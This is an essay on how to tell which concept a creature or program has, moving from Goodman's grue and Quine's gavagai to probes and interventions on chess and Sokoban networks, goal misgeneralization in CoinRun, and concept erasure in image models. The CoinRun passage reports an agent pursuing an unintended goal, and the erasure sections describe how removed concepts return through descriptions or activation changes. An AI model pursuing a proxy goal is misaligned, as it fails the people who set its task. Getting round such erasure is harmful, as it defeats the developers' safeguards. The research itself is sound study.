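The philosopher Nelson Goodman (not the Goodman of the pigeon experiments) invented the word "grue" to raise a problem about prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines it using a future date, which we can take to be 1 January 2030. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before then, or if it is blue and nobody does.

An emerald that a gemologist examined in 2026 and found to be green is therefore also grue. An emerald first examined in 2031 is grue only if it is blue. No stone has to change colour. Every emerald the gemologist has recorded as green is also grue, so her records seem to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". But the first generalisation predicts that the emerald examined in 2031 will be blue, and the second predicts that it will be green.

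Goodman's problem is to explain why one of these generalisations gains support from its instances and the other doesn't. Some generalisations clearly gain no support this way. Finding that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to expect that the other men are too, whereas finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is a reason to expect that other pieces will.

Goodman rejected the objection that grue is suspect because its definition mentions a date. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue and examined before 2030, or green and not examined before then. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define a green thing as one that is grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise, so for them the definition of "green" would mention a date.

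The problem also arises for a pigeon that has earned food since 2026 by pecking at green chips and ignoring blue ones. Every chip it has pecked was both green and grue, and every chip it has ignored was both blue and bleen, so its past choices, however many, fit both concepts.

### What learning could show about grue

An experimenter could wait until 2030 and show the pigeon chips that nobody has examined before. If it pecked at the green ones, it would not have been classifying by grue. But it might still have been classifying by a version of grue whose date is 2040, and there will always be another version with a later date.

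She can get better evidence sooner by teaching related concepts whose boundaries the bird can encounter during the experiment. She might reward one group of pigeons for pecking at green chips all day, and another for pecking at green chips in the morning and blue ones in the afternoon. A third group would train only in the morning, with green chips, and then see both colours in the afternoon for the first time. If the second group learned much more slowly than the first, and the third went on choosing green after noon, pigeons would seem to group chips by colour regardless of the time. Slow learning would not show that pigeons can't learn a grue-like concept, since Vaughan's pigeons eventually learned sets of slides whose members shared only their link with reward.

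If pigeons ignored noon as a switching time, their behaviour would favour green over grue about as strongly as past behaviour ever favours a prediction. No experiment before 2030 can rule out that they will switch in that year, but none can rule out that they will stop eating grain then either.

Goodman's solution is that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have used it, or words that apply to the same things, in many more past predictions. When two generalisations fit the evidence equally well, Goodman prefers the one with the better entrenched word. This gives the experimenter a reason to describe her pigeon as classifying by green, but it doesn't follow that the pigeon has the concept green. Each of its pecks fits both green and grue, so we can't count how often the bird has relied on one rather than the other.

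Ease of learning could also help with a strange pair of concepts that involves no dates. In *Dividing Reality* (1993), the philosopher Eli Hirsch asks what is wrong with some peculiar ways of classifying things. *Practically Strange* (1996), a review of the book, describes one of his invented languages, which has no word for green or for circular. Instead it has "gricular" for anything green or circular, "grincular" for anything green or not circular, and "ngricular" for anything circular or not green. Its speakers can still say everything that English speakers can. A thing that is both gricular and grincular must be green, since it cannot be both circular and not circular, and one that is both gricular and ngricular must be circular.

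Suppose one of these speakers finds coins under cards with a green square and a green circle, but nothing under a card with a red square. The coins were under the green cards, which were also the gricular ones. The experimenter offers her a card with a red circle, which is gricular but not green. If she pays to turn it over, she may be thinking in terms of gricular things. If she leaves it alone, and makes the same kind of choice with many other pairs of features, the meanings of her words are probably more unusual than the concepts she thinks with.

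### Quine's rabbit

Quine imagined a linguist learning a language unrelated to any she knows. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But "gavagai" might apply to undetached rabbit parts, such as a foot still on the rabbit, or to rabbit stages, momentary slices of a rabbit's life. She can't point to a rabbit without also pointing to some of its parts and to its present stage.

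These three concepts apply to different things, since a rabbit's foot is an undetached rabbit part but not a rabbit. But any possible scene that contains a rabbit, an undetached rabbit part or a rabbit stage contains all three, so we cannot find out which concept a creature has by showing it different scenes. *Dissonant Notes on the Theory of Reference* reports that Quine argued at least four times that no behavioural evidence favours rabbits over the alternatives.

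The linguist might point to an ear, then to a foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. The answer should be yes if the word applies to rabbits and no if it applies to rabbit parts. But the encyclopedia article *Quine, Willard van Orman* explains that she can't ask this until she has translated the language's words for sameness. The phrase she takes to mean "is the same as" may mean "belongs to the same rabbit as", in which case someone talking about parts will also answer yes.

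### Evans on white rabbits

Gareth Evans, who also proposed the generality constraint, replied in *Identity and Predication* (1975) by looking at how words combine. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, sets out his argument against the hypothesis that "rabbit" applies to undetached rabbit parts. Anyone who holds it must also say what "white" applies to, and Evans considers three possibilities:

- **White things.** A brown rabbit's white foot is white and is a rabbit part, so a brown rabbit with a white foot makes "white rabbit" apply.
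- **Parts of white rabbits.** "White rabbit" now works, but "white house" doesn't.
- **Parts of any white thing.** "White house" works too, but the brown rabbit's white foot is itself a white thing, so its toes count as white and the first problem returns.

If "rabbit" applies to whole rabbits, "white" can simply apply to white things, and both phrases come out right.

Williams shows how a defender of Quine could avoid this problem. "White" could apply to a part if that part, together with everything that belongs with it, has a white outer surface. What belongs with it would depend on the conversation. Suppose a black rabbit has one white ear. When people are talking about rabbits, the tip of that ear belongs with the rest of the rabbit, so it doesn't count as white. It does count as white when they are talking about ears, because then it belongs only with the rest of the ear.

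Jerry Fodor found a harder case in 1993. No ear is a rabbit, but the tip of a rabbit's ear is part of both. If "rabbit" applies to rabbit parts and "ear" to ear parts, then "something is both a rabbit and an ear" seems to be true. A defender of the parts hypothesis can reply that this is true only if the topic changes from rabbits to ears in the middle of the sentence. Williams still regards the case as a serious problem, because it is not clear what would stop the topic from changing. If someone tugged the black rabbit's ear and said "this is a white ear, but it is also a mostly black rabbit", we would take it as a joke, but on the parts hypothesis it would be true.

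Rabbit stages cause fewer difficulties. "A rabbit was running and is now sitting still" can be true of a sitting stage because it belongs with an earlier, running stage. A hutch contains infinitely many rabbit stages over a day, but people might count stages that belong together as one. Williams finds nothing in how we talk about time, number or colour that rules this out. Evans conceded that he had shown only that some plausible versions of Quine's hypotheses fail.

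### Combination without sentences

A fox doesn't combine words, but its expectations about rabbits may fit together in a way that serves the same purpose. An experimenter could look for at least three signs that an animal or infant thinks of whole objects:

- **Tracking.** A fox sees a pair of ears vanish behind one end of a log and a tail appear at the other, and goes on with the same chase.
- **Counting.** Xu and Carey's ten-month-olds seemed to expect two objects after seeing a duck and a ball together, although each toy had many parts.
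- **Moving together.** An infant sees a hand pull a toy duck's tail and is surprised if the head stays where it was.

Quine could answer all three. The fox might expect rabbit parts to appear near other parts of the same rabbit. The infant might count parts as one when they belong to the same toy, and she might expect undetached parts to move together because they do.

A closer substitute for "white rabbit" would combine two things that an animal has learned separately. A dog might learn that fetching any white toy earns food when the left lamp is lit, and that fetching any toy rabbit earns food when the right lamp is lit. The experimenter then lights both lamps for the first time and offers a small white rabbit and a large brown one with a white foot. The foot is as big as the whole white rabbit, so the dog cannot succeed by choosing the toy with more white. If the dog applies "white" and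 "rabbit" separately to parts, both toys should seem equally good, but if it applies them to whole toys, it should choose the white rabbit.

Choosing the white rabbit would count against the simplest version of the parts hypothesis, but not against Williams's version, on which a part is white only if the whole rabbit is. Williams's version can explain the dog's choice only by using the whole rabbit to specify which parts belong together, and the same is true of Quine's answers about the fox and the infant. Evans thought we should prefer the simpler theory, and that a word should apply to things whose boundaries its speakers are sensitive to. By this standard, a fox that aims its leap at the outline of a rabbit, and pays no attention to where the ear joins the head, is thinking of rabbits rather than parts. The standard also counts against stages, since the fox reacts when a rabbit arrives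 or leaves but not when one momentary stage follows another.

We prefer simple theories in the rest of science without concluding that they describe only our own habits. Quine could reply that simplicity is a virtue of our theory and gives us no further information about the fox, but this reply seems inadequate without a reason to treat animals differently.

### A car leaving a garage

The grue and gricular cases group things differently from ordinary classification, while another of Hirsch's languages differs in what it treats as one thing. It has no word for a car, but calls a car in a garage an "incar". Korman (2016), in *Objects*, explains that an incar looks just like a car in a garage but ceases to exist if its matter leaves the garage. The language uses "outcar" for what we would call a car, or part of a car, outside a garage.

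When a car four metres long leaves a garage at one metre a second, we say that it moves into the street without changing size. Speakers of an imagined language say instead that an incar shrinks at the doorway while an outcar grows there. After one second the incar is three metres long and the outcar one metre, and after four seconds only the outcar is left. Yet these speakers act as we do. They use the same key for the outcar as for the incar, and if someone dents an incar in the evening, they expect a dent in the outcar the next morning.

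Hirsch asks whether people with such strange words must also think strangely. Their words alone can't settle this. Their normal driving can't either, because they might think in terms of incars and also believe that an outcar always inherits the dents and locks of the incar it replaces. This is an unusual form of the belief hypothesis, since the beliefs would hide a difference in concepts instead of imitating one.

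A quick, unplanned response would be better evidence. For example, an experimenter could first use ordinary scenes to check that people notice a second dot sooner when it appears on the same object as the first than when it appears equally far away on another object. She could then show a car halfway out of a garage, with the first dot on the bonnet and the second on the boot, and compare this scene with one where the car is entirely in the street.

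| Speakers of the strange language | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Are no slower when the doorway comes between the dots | Only their words are strange |
| Are slower, but not while rehearsing digits | They silently use the words during the task |
| Are slower even while rehearsing digits | They see or think of the car as two things |

English speakers would have to do the same task, since a door frame might slow anyone down. The experimenter should also include a spatial task, as in the study of Russian blues. If babies in the community who did not yet understand any words for a toy expected it to stay one thing as it passed through a doorway, the adults would probably have started with ordinary concepts and learned unusual names. Hirsch thinks people are born disposed to pick out objects as they do, which would make this result likely.

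The strange speakers need not be wrong about anything. In *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, Hirsch (2005) argues that typical philosophical disputes about which physical objects exist are merely verbal. He imagines a community for each side of the dispute, talking as that side does, and holds that each community speaks the truth in its own language. By the same reasoning, someone who says that an incar has just ceased to exist does not contradict an English speaker who says that nothing has been destroyed. Korman, who denies that there are any incars, might disagree. Even if Hirsch is right that both communities speak truly, they could still think differently.

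Hirsch, in *Dividing reality*, also considers whether strange ways of classifying things must be constructed out of ordinary ones. If they must, speakers would need the ordinary concepts first, and strange words could never replace them completely. He criticises this view, along with the suggestions that language has to follow natural kinds and that ordinary words are more practical. According to the philosopher Ted Sider, Hirsch still accepts that some predicates match the world's real divisions better than others. That might make "green" a better word than "gricular", but a person can think with either.

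### Whether there is a fact to find

If no behaviour could distinguish two concepts, there may be no fact about which of them a creature has. Quine concluded this about rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages, and it goes further than Davidson's doubts about the dog or Beck's claim that animals' thoughts don't fit into sentences. It is much less plausible for green and grue, because the two concepts would lead to different choices after 2030, and there may well be a fact about what the pigeon would do then even if nobody checks. Even where Quine is right, the consequences for concept change are limited. It would make no sense to say that a fox had replaced the concept of a rabbit with the concept of a rabbit stage, but a child could still replace a single concept of heaviness with separate concepts of weight and density.

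Others think that a concept's causes or its biological function settle what it applies to. Causes alone don't help much here because, as Williams points out, a rabbit's parts and stages usually help cause whatever the rabbit causes a speaker to say. Function may do better. On the theory Shea describes, a concept refers to the things that made past behaviour succeed. A fox that waits outside a burrow succeeds because the rabbit that went in is still there and will come out in one piece. This explains the fox's success more directly than anything about separate parts, but a series of connected stages would explain it equally well.

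Appealing to function also fails to separate green from grue unless we say more about what explains success. Every ripe green fruit that fed a pigeon's ancestors was also grue. A defender of function has to say that the birds succeeded because the fruit was green, and that its being grue made no difference. That seems right, but it relies on the distinction between lawlike generalizations, like the one about copper, and accidental ones, like the one about third sons, which Goodman was trying to explain.

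A third response appeals to what goes on inside the creature. A pigeon that classified by grue would need something in its brain that changed its response to newly found green things in 2030. If nothing in the bird keeps track of years, or of whether anyone has examined a thing before, it is classifying by green. Goodman showed that each vocabulary can be defined in terms of the other, but this doesn't show that both concepts would need equally complicated brains. Someone could describe light, dyes and nerve cells in grue-like terms as well, but she would have to rewrite much of physics to avoid the conclusion that the pigeon classifies by green.

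Internal structure could also separate the concept of a rabbit from the concept of rabbit parts, if a fox turned out to keep a single lasting record for each rabbit and add the ears and tail to it as details. Similar records could show whether the strange speakers think of a car in a doorway as one thing or two. Researchers can examine such structure much more thoroughly in an artificial network than in a fox. Even a complete description of it would probably not separate rabbits from rabbit stages, because a lasting record of a rabbit could equally be of a connected series of rabbit stages. Anyone who thinks there is a fact of the matter for this pair has to rely on simplicity or on Evans's point about boundaries.

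## Game-playing programs: concepts learned without language

Researchers can pause a program that has learned to play a game, read off everything happening inside it and change one part to see what happens, which nobody can do with the brain of a fox in mid-chase. The program's core is an artificial neural network, which turns a description of the game into a series of long lists of numbers, called activations, and finally into a move. Many of these programs learn only by playing, so they have no words that could be attached to a different concept.

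DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. If its network classifies positions as human players do, it cannot have learned those classes from their vocabulary.

### Reading a concept off a network

To find out whether a network distinguishes positions in which a player has both bishops, researchers can train a linear probe. They label many positions by whether the player has the pair, and record the activations z₁, z₂ and so on at one layer of the network. A computer then finds a weight for each activation, and a constant b, that make p close to 1 for positions with the pair and close to 0 for the others:

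s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose a layer had only three activations, and training produced weights of 0, 4 and −2 and a constant of −1. For a position with activations of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1, s would be 0 + 3.2 − 0.2 − 1, or 2, which makes p about 0.88. The researchers then test the probe on positions it was not trained on. They keep the probe simple because a more powerful classifier might compute the answer from activations that record only where the pieces stand.

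McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes on every layer of AlphaZero's network at many stages of its training. Some of the concept labels came from Stockfish 8, a chess program that scores features such as king safety and threats. The researchers defined another 116 concepts themselves, including forks and pins. As controls, they trained some probes on the board position alone and others with random numbers in place of the labels.

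The probes detected many of the human concepts more accurately as training went on. Early in training, they predicted very little of Stockfish's overall score for a position. After 64,000 training steps, they accounted for more than 75 per cent of its variation after the network's tenth layer. Accuracy for threats of checkmate rose from layer to layer. The probes failed to detect a few concepts throughout, and the concepts they predicted poorly mostly concerned pawns.

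One result may reflect a change of concept within the network. After about 100,000 training steps, probes on the later layers became worse at predicting how Stockfish assesses the balance of pieces. AlphaZero may have stopped assessing this as Stockfish does, but McGrath and colleagues point out that a probe's accuracy can also drop in later layers because the network has already used and discarded the information, or has stored it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

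### Teaching a program's concepts to grandmasters

A probe can find only the concepts that someone thought to label. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people might not have. They looked for directions in its activations that separated the lines of play it chose from worse ones. Each direction is a set of weights, like those of a probe.

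The search produced many candidate directions. The researchers kept a direction only if it was teachable, meaning that training another network on positions that strongly exemplified it helped that network choose better moves in other positions of the same kind. The direction also had to contain something hard to reconstruct from human games.

Four grandmasters then chose moves in positions that illustrated some of the remaining concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero chose, and tried new positions, on which all four did better. They learned from examples rather than definitions, so they may have begun to acquire a concept before anyone had a word for it.

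The study tested only four grandmasters and counted an answer as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero. The grandmasters may only have become more willing to play the surprising moves that AlphaZero often prefers. An experimenter could test this by including positions that exemplify a concept the players had not studied. A general taste for surprising moves should improve their scores on those too. The study also didn't rule out the use of language by the players, since a grandmaster can describe an unfamiliar idea to herself in familiar chess terms.

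### Changing a feature to see what it does

A probe may read information that the network never uses, or it may read something that merely accompanies the concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and note that testing a probe on new positions does not solve the second, because the accompanying feature may be present there too. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also distinguishes probes, which show that information is present, from interventions, which show that behaviour depends on it.

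In an intervention, the researcher leaves the game as it is, changes the activations that seem to represent a concept, and checks whether the program then behaves as if the concept applied. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with a program that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, an agent walks around an eight-by-eight grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull them, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The program had learned by trial and error, without a built-in model for predicting the results of its moves.

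The researchers guessed that the agent plans with two concepts that apply to single squares: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either can also take the value "never". The researchers labelled each square using the agent's later moves, and a probe predicted the label from the 32 activations at the matching place in the network. These probes did far better than probes that read the board itself, so the network had already computed much of what is needed to predict where the agent would go.

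Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. To divert the agent, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its weights for a suitable direction to the activations at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. For comparison, they added random weights of similar size. The table gives the percentage of successes over 200 levels of each type.

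| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random weights often worked too, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can steer the agent away from it. Their success rate varied widely between sets, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The probe weights still did much better, except for the box's route at the first layer, where their advantage was smaller.

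Two other findings support the claim that the agent was planning. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps before acting, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved, as they should if the agent was using the time to refine a plan. During the first part of training, the agent also began to benefit from extra time around when the two concepts became readable.

It is less certain that the researchers identified the concepts exactly. If the weights for "never" also made a square register as a wall, the agent would take the long route because it represented the short one as blocked. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) argues generally that an intervention should change the intended information without disturbing the rest. In the Sokoban case, an experimenter could train a probe for walls and check whether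 it responds to the altered squares.

The effect also has to last. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that changing one action alters the history that later decisions depend on, so looking only at the next action can miss the result. Bush and colleagues avoided this problem by following the agent to the end of the level.

Researchers have since intervened on stronger chess programs. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) extracts features from the network of LC0, an open-source program, traces how some features affect others as the network chooses a move, and checks these pathways by making targeted changes. This comes closer than the earlier work on AlphaZero to showing what a feature contributes, though the main evidence is a detailed case study.

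### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin without dying. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. Only the coin gave a reward. "Reach the coin" and "go right" therefore fitted every training level equally well, and would lead to different behaviour only on levels outside the training set.

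When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end. It still avoided obstacles competently, so it had not just got lost in an unfamiliar level. But its behaviour fitted "go right" and "go to the wall" equally well. To tell these apart, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time.

The network also has a critic, a part that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The training method uses these estimates to improve the part that chooses moves. The estimates were highest just before the agent passed through the wall, and on average a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The part that chooses moves therefore fitted "go right", while the critic fitted "be at the wall", so it may be a mistake to ask which concept the whole agent has. The Pluto speaker might be divided in a similar way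 if she used one concept in speech and another in sorting.

Later figures suggest that such an agent largely ignores the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that in *CoinRun* an agent of this kind got a randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a program that just kept moving or jumping right got it in 55.50 per cent. They attributed the small difference to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and traps. However, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than they would expect if it could not see the coin, so it may be weakly attracted to the coin.

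More varied training largely solves the problem. In the original study, agents did much better when even 2 per cent of training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level learned to find coins anywhere in the level. Armstrong and colleagues instead had their program produce two hypotheses about what earned the reward, and a person chose the right one. After retraining on that hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. This result is harder to check because the method is proprietary.

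An agent can also miss the coin because it is incompetent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) distinguishes this from pursuing the wrong goal by also scoring agents on the unintended goal, for which they were not rewarded. An agent that fails at the intended goal but does well at the unintended one is still capable but has learned to pursue something else.

None of this shows whether the original agent had a concept of a coin. Its network may have distinguished coins from everything else without this affecting where the agent went, or it may have registered only a yellow patch beside a wall. In either case, we would expect the agent to run past the coin.

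### What would count as replacement

If an agent that ignored the coin is retrained to fetch it, the agent may have learned a new concept, or it may only have learned to move in response to a feature it already represented. Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues suggests a clearer test. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it seems to have relied mostly on colour.

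Suppose researchers train an agent in mazes with yellow and red coins and yellow and red gems, and reward it for fetching anything yellow. They retrain one copy to fetch red things and avoid yellow ones. This copy can keep its old grouping and reverse its response to each group, as a pigeon can in a full reversal. They retrain another copy to fetch coins of either colour and avoid gems. That copy has to group yellow coins with red ones, much as in a partial reversal, which it cannot do by colour alone.

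Before retraining, the researchers would find the direction in the network's activations that represents yellow, and confirm that adding it where the network represents a red gem makes the agent approach the gem. They would also test a probe for shape. After retraining, they could repeat the intervention. They could also retrain only the last layer of a fresh copy of the original agent. This layer turns existing activations into moves but cannot form new features in earlier layers.

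| Measurement | Old concept, new action | Another existing feature took over | New concept formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a red gem register as yellow, after retraining | Agent now avoids it | Little effect | Little effect |
| Probe for shape on the original agent | Could go either way | Succeeds | Fails |
| Retraining only the last layer | Enough | Enough | Not enough |

The middle column is the hardest to classify. If a concept has to be something the agent uses, a shape feature that affected nothing was not a concept until retraining made it one. But if any stable feature counts as a concept, the agent had both concepts all along and switched between them. We can measure which of these histories occurred, but not which description to prefer.

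Retraining may also shift the direction for yellow to a different set of activations, so that the old direction has no effect even though the agent still uses colour to choose. The researchers should therefore look for the direction again in the retrained network. They should also train another copy for just as long with the original rewards, to see how much such directions drift when the concept doesn't change.

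The agent may retain the old grouping even if colour no longer affects its choices. To test this, the researchers could restore the original rewards and check whether the agent learns to fetch yellow things much faster than an agent trained only on shape. If it does, that would suggest that the new concept had suppressed the old one without erasing it, as science lessons seem to do with people's earlier concepts.

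### Whose concept is it?

One objection to probing is that it reintroduces word meanings. The chess network has no words, but a researcher who asks whether it has the concept of a fork starts with the word "fork" and a set of positions it applies to. If the probe succeeds, some combination of activations matches how the word applies to the positions tested. The network may still divide up chess quite differently. Chater and Heyes raised a similar difficulty about pigeons, because the experimenters had chosen the category of trees.

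McGrath and colleagues concede that their choice of labels is arbitrary, since another chess program or a grandmaster would assess threats differently. They also examined the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest out. In all 12 of those where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's score does not need to reflect this, because the program looks further ahead when pieces are being exchanged. The errors therefore reveal a difference between the label and what the network represents, which the probe's accuracy alone would not have shown.

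Human labels may also fit some parts of a network better than others. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that human concepts fade in the deeper layers of a chess network. This could mean that those layers use concepts of their own, or only that they store the human ones in a form that is harder to detect.

Researchers can find features without labels and interpret them afterwards. *Chessformer* (2026) does this with a chess network called Maia-3, and reports that many features correspond to tactics such as forks and pins, with the strongest activity on the squares involved. Someone still has to look at the positions that activate each feature and decide what they have in common. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that one component of Maia-3 suppressed "aimless" knight moves,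 but it is unlikely that anything in the network corresponds exactly to "aimless". Finding features without labels may also miss the concept a researcher is looking for, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out.

The objection limits how precisely we can say which concept a program has, but the test still doesn't require the program to use language. The Sokoban agent took the long route because Bush and colleagues added numbers to its activations, and it would have done so whatever they called the concept. An intervention can also show that a label is wrong, if the program's behaviour changes in a way we wouldn't expect from the label.

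A researcher can also look for a change without naming any concept. She could show a network the same 1,000 positions before and after retraining, and each time measure how similar its activations are for each of the 499,500 pairs. If some pairs have become less similar and others more so, the network's grouping of positions has changed. She would still have to choose the positions, and intervene on the network to find out whether the new grouping affects the program's moves.

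## Image and language models: a word disconnected or a concept removed

Unlike a game-playing program, a text-to-image model has words that can be disconnected from its concepts, because it learns from pictures and their captions together. It turns a request such as "a dog on a beach" into a new picture. Developers sometimes alter such a model so that it no longer draws a particular thing, such as a celebrity or a copyrighted character, which they call concept erasure. If the altered model stops drawing dogs when someone types "dog", the developers may have removed its capacity to depict dogs, or they may only have disconnected the word. In the second case, the model would be like a Pluto speaker who uses "planet" differently but thinks as before.

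### How text steers a picture

Many of these programs are diffusion models. As Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, developers add random noise to pictures and train a neural network to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. A text encoder turns the request into lists of numbers, which influence each step through the network's cross-attention layers. The word "dog" steers the process towards a dog, but what a dog looks like depends on the rest of the network.

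Suppose developers want the model to treat "dog" as it treats a vaguer word, "animal". Write ε for the noise that the original network predicts and ε′ for the noise that the altered one predicts. One family of methods adjusts the network to make this sum as small as possible:

‖ε′("dog") − ε("animal")‖² + ‖ε′(other requests) − ε(other requests)‖²

The first term makes the altered network respond to "dog" as the original responded to "animal", and the second keeps its other responses unchanged. Another family of methods changes only the cross-attention layers, so that "dog" has the same effect there as "animal". Both goals concern only how the network responds to certain words, so a method could achieve them perfectly and still leave the network able to draw dogs.

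Pham and colleagues argue that a single word is a poor way to specify the concept to remove. People can describe the same thing in many ways, and related concepts overlap inside the network, so removing "man" also makes a model worse at drawing women. Their method instead trains on the target concept in varied contexts, and they report more thorough removal with less damage to other concepts. But it still identifies a concept by a set of descriptions.

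### Avoiding a thing or losing the ability to draw it

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, tested seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object, such as churches and golf balls, and three artistic styles. They distinguish avoidance, in which the text no longer guides image generation to the target, from destruction of the model's capacity to produce it. Ordinary prompts could not show which had happened, because a classifier found the target in fewer than 5 per cent of the pictures from every altered model.

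The researchers varied the inputs, and in some tests added pictorial context to the text. The target concept often reappeared after methods that had mainly changed how text guides image generation, and much less after methods that had made the concept itself unlikely to be generated. But the tests did not always agree, and some models that did well when only the text varied did worse with pictorial context. Pictorial tests can also mislead, because the picture supplied may already show part of the target, and a classifier might count that part as the model's own output.

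The pictures the altered models drew instead of the target provide further evidence. Some methods led to one consistent substitute, usually something close to the target, while others led to a variety of pictures. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model should draw the nearest thing it can if the word still guides image generation towards dogs but the model can't produce one, and that the pictures should vary if the word no longer guides generation towards anything in particular. They add that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent substitute too.

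More thorough removal did more damage elsewhere. When asked for unrelated things, the model altered by the gentlest method produced recognisable ones 75 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the harshest. This damage makes it harder to claim that a model has lost one particular concept, just as a person who can barely draw anything after a brain injury hasn't specifically lost the concept of a dog. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports a newer method with a better balance, which raised the rate of successful erasure from 14 to 97 per cent while a score for how well pictures match their descriptions fell only from 25.8 to 24.6. These figures come from the pictures alone, so they don't show whether the concept was destroyed or is only being avoided.

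### Names, descriptions and kinds

Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) designed a test called *EMMA* to find out whether erasure removes more than the link between a concept and its name. It covers 206 concepts and compares requests that name the target with requests that describe it without naming it. Most of the five methods they tested were noticeably worse at erasing a target when the request described it. This is good evidence that the models could still draw many of the targets, but a description also uses words. The developers may have disconnected the word "dog" but not the words for everything typical of dogs.

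Other failures are harder to interpret. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) erased broad classes such as "vehicle" from models, then asked for members of those classes, such as cars. In six categories, the members still appeared more than 80 per cent of the time. Saha and colleagues count this as a failure because a car is a vehicle, which is right if the aim was to stop the model from drawing any vehicle. But a model that had lost only the general concept might still draw cars, just as a child can have the concept of a car before she has the concept of a vehicle.

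Erasure also affects more than it should. Saha and colleagues found that removing "red car" could spoil pictures of red buses, and Wei and colleagues found that erasure damaged things resembling the target more than things chosen at random. How much damage is too much depends on what the concept covers. Lu and colleagues ask whether a model that has lost Van Gogh's style should also lose Edvard Munch's. The answer may depend on what we want the concept for, as with Haslanger's supposed breed of dog.

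Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, kept the requests unchanged and used information from the original model to intervene on the altered models' activations. This brought back some targets, such as everyday objects, much more often than random interventions did, but had little effect on most artistic styles and copyrighted characters. In a later, preplanned test with cats, the effect was considerably smaller. The classifiers also accepted fragments, such as cat fur without a cat.

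The intervention carries information about the target, so it may have supplied what the altered model had lost, much as a picture lets someone who has forgotten what a cat looks like trace one. Shi and colleagues therefore leave open how much the altered models retained.

### One label for two categories

Vera (2026), in *Lexical Consensus*, taught artificial agents new words for photographs of animals and vehicles, rather than erasing words they already had. Lewis Carroll had invented the words, which included "slithy" and "vorpal". A pretrained network, which Vera kept fixed throughout, turned each photograph into a list of numbers. The simplest agents averaged the numbers for five examples of each label, then gave each new photograph the label with the nearest average. A label could cover one category or two.

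| What each label covered | Photographs labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| One category | 94% |
| Two similar categories | 85% |
| Two moderately different categories | 65% |
| Two very different categories | 53% |

With three labels to choose from, guessing would give about 33 per cent. Dissimilar pairs of categories were much harder than similar ones, perhaps partly because an average of two very different categories may resemble neither. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents that stored every example did no better. A label for two categories probably also came with only two or three examples of each, which might explain part of the drop from one category to two, but not the gap between similar and dissimilar pairs. In a further experiment with 100 pairs of categories, accuracy depended on how similar the fixed network's representations of the photographs were (p < 10⁻⁷). It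 did not depend significantly on how closely related the two categories were in a database of word meanings (p = 0.66).

The underlying categories stayed the same when the labels changed, but the design largely guaranteed this. The network was fixed, so it gave a photograph of a frog the same numbers whether "slithy" covered only frogs or both frogs and ships. Only the agents' record of what each label covered could change.

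Vera also let agents that had seen different examples compare their labels and settle on shared ones. They became unanimous about 98 per cent of the photographs, but their averages for each label barely moved closer together. When each agent was given a small adjustable layer, using agreement to adjust it brought the averages no closer than keeping it fixed. However, agents that never compared labels were already unanimous about 93 per cent of the photographs, so reaching agreement could change little.

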